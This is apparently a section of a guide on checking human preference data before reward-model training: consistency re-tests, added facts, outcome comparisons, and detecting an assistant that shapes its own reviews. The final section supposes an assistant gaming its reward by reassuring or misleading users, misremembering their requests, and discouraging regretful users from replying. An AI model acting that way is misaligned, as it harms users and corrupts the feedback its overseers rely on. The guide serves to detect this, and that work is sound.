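Before training an assistant on users' later judgments, a developer should check that those judgments are stable. The simplest way is to ask some questions again without showing people their earlier answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had originally called one answer much better (74%) than slightly better (59%).

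Two different situations could produce a repeat rate of 68%. Everyone might have a settled preference and misreport it one time in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or 36% of people might have a firm preference while the rest choose at random, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 is also 0.68. The developer can average out the errors in the first situation by asking more people, but in the second, most of the answers are random and don't reflect any preference.

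The content of an exchange can help explain why someone scores it inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that in 57% of these cases people had no plausible basis for a preference. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

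This check fails if people choose the same answer little more often than chance would predict. The developer should then stop asking about that kind of conversation, or record no preference. Discarding inconsistent people instead can introduce a new bias. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated less consistently also rated prompts as less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether such filtering improves a trained model.

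People can give highly consistent answers and still interpret the question differently. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "supportive", and both will pass a consistency check. The developer can detect this by asking a few respondents what they took the question to mean.

### Adding facts

A considered preference should hold when the person learns relevant facts. To test this, the developer can show a random half of respondents a fact they may have lacked and have everyone judge the answers again. For the café owner, the fact might be the typical rent for cafés on her street. If many people in the informed half switch to the sober answer and few in the other half do, the original judgments were not well enough informed to train on. The developer should then use the informed half's new judgments or include the fact in the question from then on.

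A third group should see a true but irrelevant fact, such as the length of the street. If they switch as often as the informed group, people are responding mainly to the hint that they should reconsider rather than to the facts.

The developer shouldn't just remind people what they chose and ask whether they stand by it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice. In 200 trials, the software secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't report the switch in 91% of these trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone holds the preference they are explaining.

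Wu also found that the usual test of a reward model can miss bad data. When he reversed 10% of the training preferences, the share of comparisons the model predicted correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of his two models, reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. Developers should therefore check the judgments before training rather than rely on the model's accuracy afterwards.

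### Comparing judgments with regret and outcomes

If the judgments are worth training on, they should also match what later happens to users. The developer can check this by sorting conversations into five groups by how strongly its model predicts that users would approve on reflection. Regret and reversals should both become rarer from the lowest group to the highest. Reversals include cancelled bookings, returned purchases and code that someone has to rewrite within a month.

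The check fails if people in the highest group regret their decisions as often as those in the lowest. It fails more seriously if approval rises while outcomes get worse, as happened with the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate feedback. In that case the developer should not train on the judgments at all, because a more capable assistant would get better at winning approval for bad advice.

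Records of reversals can also cover people who never answer questions. If these users cancel bookings twice as often as those who reply, the replies probably understate regret. But luck affects single cases, and an owner whose café has closed may still approve of the advice that led her to take the risk. The developer should therefore look for patterns across large groups. A study the size of BITE's, with eight participants, couldn't establish a trend across five groups.

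### Watching for an assistant that influences its own reviews

Once a developer trains an assistant on April reviews, the assistant becomes more likely to do anything before April that improves those reviews. It might give better advice in January, or it might spend the following months reassuring the café owner that her losses are normal.

A developer can look for this by randomly assigning which version of the assistant handles the January conversation and which handles the later ones. The invented results below show the share of users who say in the review that the January advice was right.

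| | Old version handles later conversations | New version handles later conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old version gives the January advice | 54% | 68% |
| New version gives the January advice | 55% | 70% |

The new version's January advice accounts for one or two points of the rise from 54% to 70%, and its later conversations account for about 15. Those conversations changed how people judge advice they had already been given. A developer that compared only the old version with the new one would attribute the whole rise to better advice.

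The new version may have caused the change without manipulation, by helping people recover from a bad start and leaving them in a forgiving mood. To find out, the developer can ask in the review what share of sales a café can normally afford to spend on rent. If users of the new version answer less accurately, it probably gained their approval by misleading them. Even if their answers are accurate, the developer shouldn't attribute the extra 15 points to the January advice.

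An assistant can also improve its reviews by influencing who replies. Suppose the assistant in the case that opened this section made regretful users feel that their troubles were their own fault, and their response rate fell from 20% to 2%. The developer would receive 40 contented replies and 4 regretful ones. Measured regret would fall from 50% to 9%, although nobody was happier with the advice. Developers should therefore track the response rate along with the ratings, and repeat the intensive follow-up whenever a new version changes either.

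No experiment has yet measured how much a deployed assistant influences users' later reviews. Wu's study is the closest evidence, but in it the researcher switched people's choices and no assistant tried to persuade them. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a switched choice went on to prefer it, and in which reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. If an assistant wrongly reminded the café owner that she had asked only for encouragement in January, she might come to believe it and judge the answer accordingly. This is another reason to show her the original conversation in the review. Separate software should choose the review's date and wording, and the assistant shouldn't know when the review is due or whether she will get one.
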